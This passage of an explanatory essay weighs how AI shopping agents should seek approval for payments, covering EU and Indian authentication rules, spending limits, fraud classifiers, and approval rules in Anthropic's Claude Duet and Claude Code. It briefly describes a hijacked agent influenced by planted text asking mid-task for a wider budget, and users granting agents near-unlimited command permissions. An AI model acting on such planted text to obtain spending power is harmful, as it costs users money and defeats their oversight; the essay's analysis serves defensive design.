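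These rules still applied in early December 2026. The European Parliament planned to vote on their replacement on 14 December, but The Paypers reports that most of the new provisions won't apply until late 2028 or 2029. According to Mondaq, a publisher of legal commentary, the new text keeps strong customer authentication and gives more detail on the exemptions. In *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, Sartor and Orban (2026) expect detailed standards on authentication and exemptions 12 months after the regulation enters into force, so the ceilings could change.

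In India, customers authenticate when they set up a recurring payment, and later payments up to a fixed limit go through without another check. In June 2022 the Reserve Bank of India raised the limit from ₹5,000 to ₹15,000 (about $190 at the time). In December 2023 it raised the limit to ₹100,000 for insurance premiums, mutual fund subscriptions and credit card bills. These payments usually go to a payee the customer already knows, so a higher limit makes sense even though the amounts are large.

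The Indian rules also required a notice at least 24 hours before each charge, so that the customer could opt out. A notice takes less attention than an approval request, because the customer can ignore it when nothing is wrong. But a customer who missed the notice was still charged, whereas Link makes no payment if the customer misses its notification.

### Designs that ask about some payments

The advance limits that OpenAI and Stripe plan would let users decide which payments an agent has to ask about. OpenAI expects to pair them with extra safeguards based on biometric checks and approval records, according to The Paypers. Visa's plans for ChatGPT combine spending limits, approved merchants and required approval steps, Fortune reports. For example, a user could let the agent spend up to $60 at five familiar shops and have it ask about everything else. When Visa and OpenAI announced their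 partnership in June, they didn't yet know exactly what users would see, according to Axios.

Companies can also use software to choose which payments to ask a person about. PYMNTS's *Four Payments Executives Define Where Automation Still Needs Human Approval* reports that the size of a payment, unfamiliar activity and conflicting information help determine when an employee steps in.

The earlier example with 100,000 payments shows why this is attractive. The classifier flags 1,088 payments, of which 89 are bad. Asking about a flagged payment instead of letting it through is therefore worth it above about $7.50, compared with about $5,500 for an unflagged one.

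Referring a payment to a person is more dangerous than blocking it. If the wallet blocked all 1,088 payments the classifier flagged, it would stop all 89 bad ones. If it asked users instead and they refused only 13.6% of the bad ones, 77 would go through.

Referral therefore works only if people take flagged requests much more seriously than ordinary ones. The banking-app experiment is some evidence that they would. With risk-based warnings and prominent cancel buttons, participants avoided 96% of the fraudulent payments. At that rate, about four of the 89 bad payments would go through. But participants also failed to complete half of the genuine payments, so users might still turn down around 500 good purchases.

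According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic details what stops Claude Duet from going rogue* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Duet uses a separate automated check to assess whether each action matches what the user wanted. Duet must also get the user's approval for certain actions, including every payment. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Claude Duet Requires Approval for Sensitive Actions* (2026) lists payments alongside sending messages, signing documents and deleting content.

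Duet can't trade securities or move money between bank accounts even if the user approves, so Anthropic doesn't rely on approval for some of the most damaging actions. It is even stricter with its Chrome extension. A user can approve a plan for Claude to work within, but Anthropic's permissions guide lists purchases among the actions Claude can't take.

Anthropic has replaced approval with a classifier for most programming commands, but it has people approve payments in Duet. The number of requests could justify the difference. Anthropic says permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, while a small-business owner might make only a few payments. Anthropic warns that in Duet, too, "too many requests teach people to tap through them", and plans to keep adjusting what Duet asks about.

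Still, Duet asks for approval of a $5 purchase as well as a $5,000 one, after software has checked both. On the illustrative numbers, asking about the $5 purchase costs far more than it saves. The best defence of asking is that Duet is new and nobody knows how often its payments are wrong. Each refusal gives Anthropic some information about that, a benefit the rule leaves out. OpenAI similarly hopes to learn from the limited rollout of its wallet. This reason weakens as the companies collect more data, so it supports asking about every purchase for a few months more than it supports doing so permanently.

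A more ambitious approach is to predict the user's answer. Wu, Yang and colleagues studied what influences people's permission decisions and built a predictive model from the results. A wallet could use such a model and ask only when the prediction was uncertain. But a model trained on the answers of someone who approves everything would learn to approve everything. Its training data would need to include decisions the user later confirmed were right, such as purchases they kept.

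### Is approving a limit just a rarer click?

Critics of approval could object that advance limits don't solve the problem. People who approve payments without reading them may approve a $500 monthly budget the same way, and that one careless approval would cover every purchase that month.

Programmers' habits support this objection. About half of Claude Code's command-line users had written rules to skip some prompts. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were nearly as broad. If these are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule gave the agent practically unlimited permission. Even if they are shares of only the users with rules, about half did. People who set limits to stop the interruptions have good reason to make them as wide as possible.

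More encouragingly, Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which suggests that people look harder at a decision covering a whole task. But people might approve budgets more readily than plans, because a plan lists things to disagree with and a budget may be only a number.

A limit also protects a distracted user better than an approval tap does, because once it is set, software applies it to every payment. If the limit is $500 a month, a hijacked agent can spend at most $500 before someone has to approve more. With per-payment approval and no monthly cap, the amount it can spend depends on how many bad requests the user approves.

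Setting limits before the agent starts shopping also helps, because the user decides before the agent has read any planted text. This advantage disappears if the agent proposes the limits halfway through the task. If it writes, "I'll need up to $300 and permission to use new shops," and the user taps "approve", the objection is correct, because the user is again judging a request that an attacker may have influenced.

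A spending limit deserves more thought than a single purchase because it covers more money. If a user's time is worth $30 an hour, spending a minute to set a $500 budget uses 50 cents' worth of time, while approving ten $50 purchases at ten seconds each uses 83 cents' worth. But a budget won't prevent an agent from buying a shirt in the wrong size, so the user still needs either a question about that purchase or an easy way to return it.

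Direct Debit, a British system for recurring payments, shows how much an easy refund can help. The customer authorises a business once to collect agreed amounts on an agreed schedule, and can cancel at any time. GoCardless's *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes a live test in which an AI agent helped donors set up regular gifts to the anti-poverty charity Trussell. Donors confirmed the arrangement in GoCardless's own checkout. GoCardless, which earns money from Direct Debits, argues that they suit agents well.

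Many people probably don't read a Direct Debit form carefully, but the Direct Debit Guarantee entitles them to a refund from their bank if a payment is taken in error. That makes *u* very small for such errors, so one careless approval costs little. A customer who gives an agent a budget without a similar guarantee has much less protection, even if the approval screen looks the same.

Wallet companies can also reject limits that are too broad. When its classifier is on, Claude Code ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, and checks those commands anyway. A wallet could similarly keep asking the user to confirm new payees and large transfers, whatever budget they have approved.
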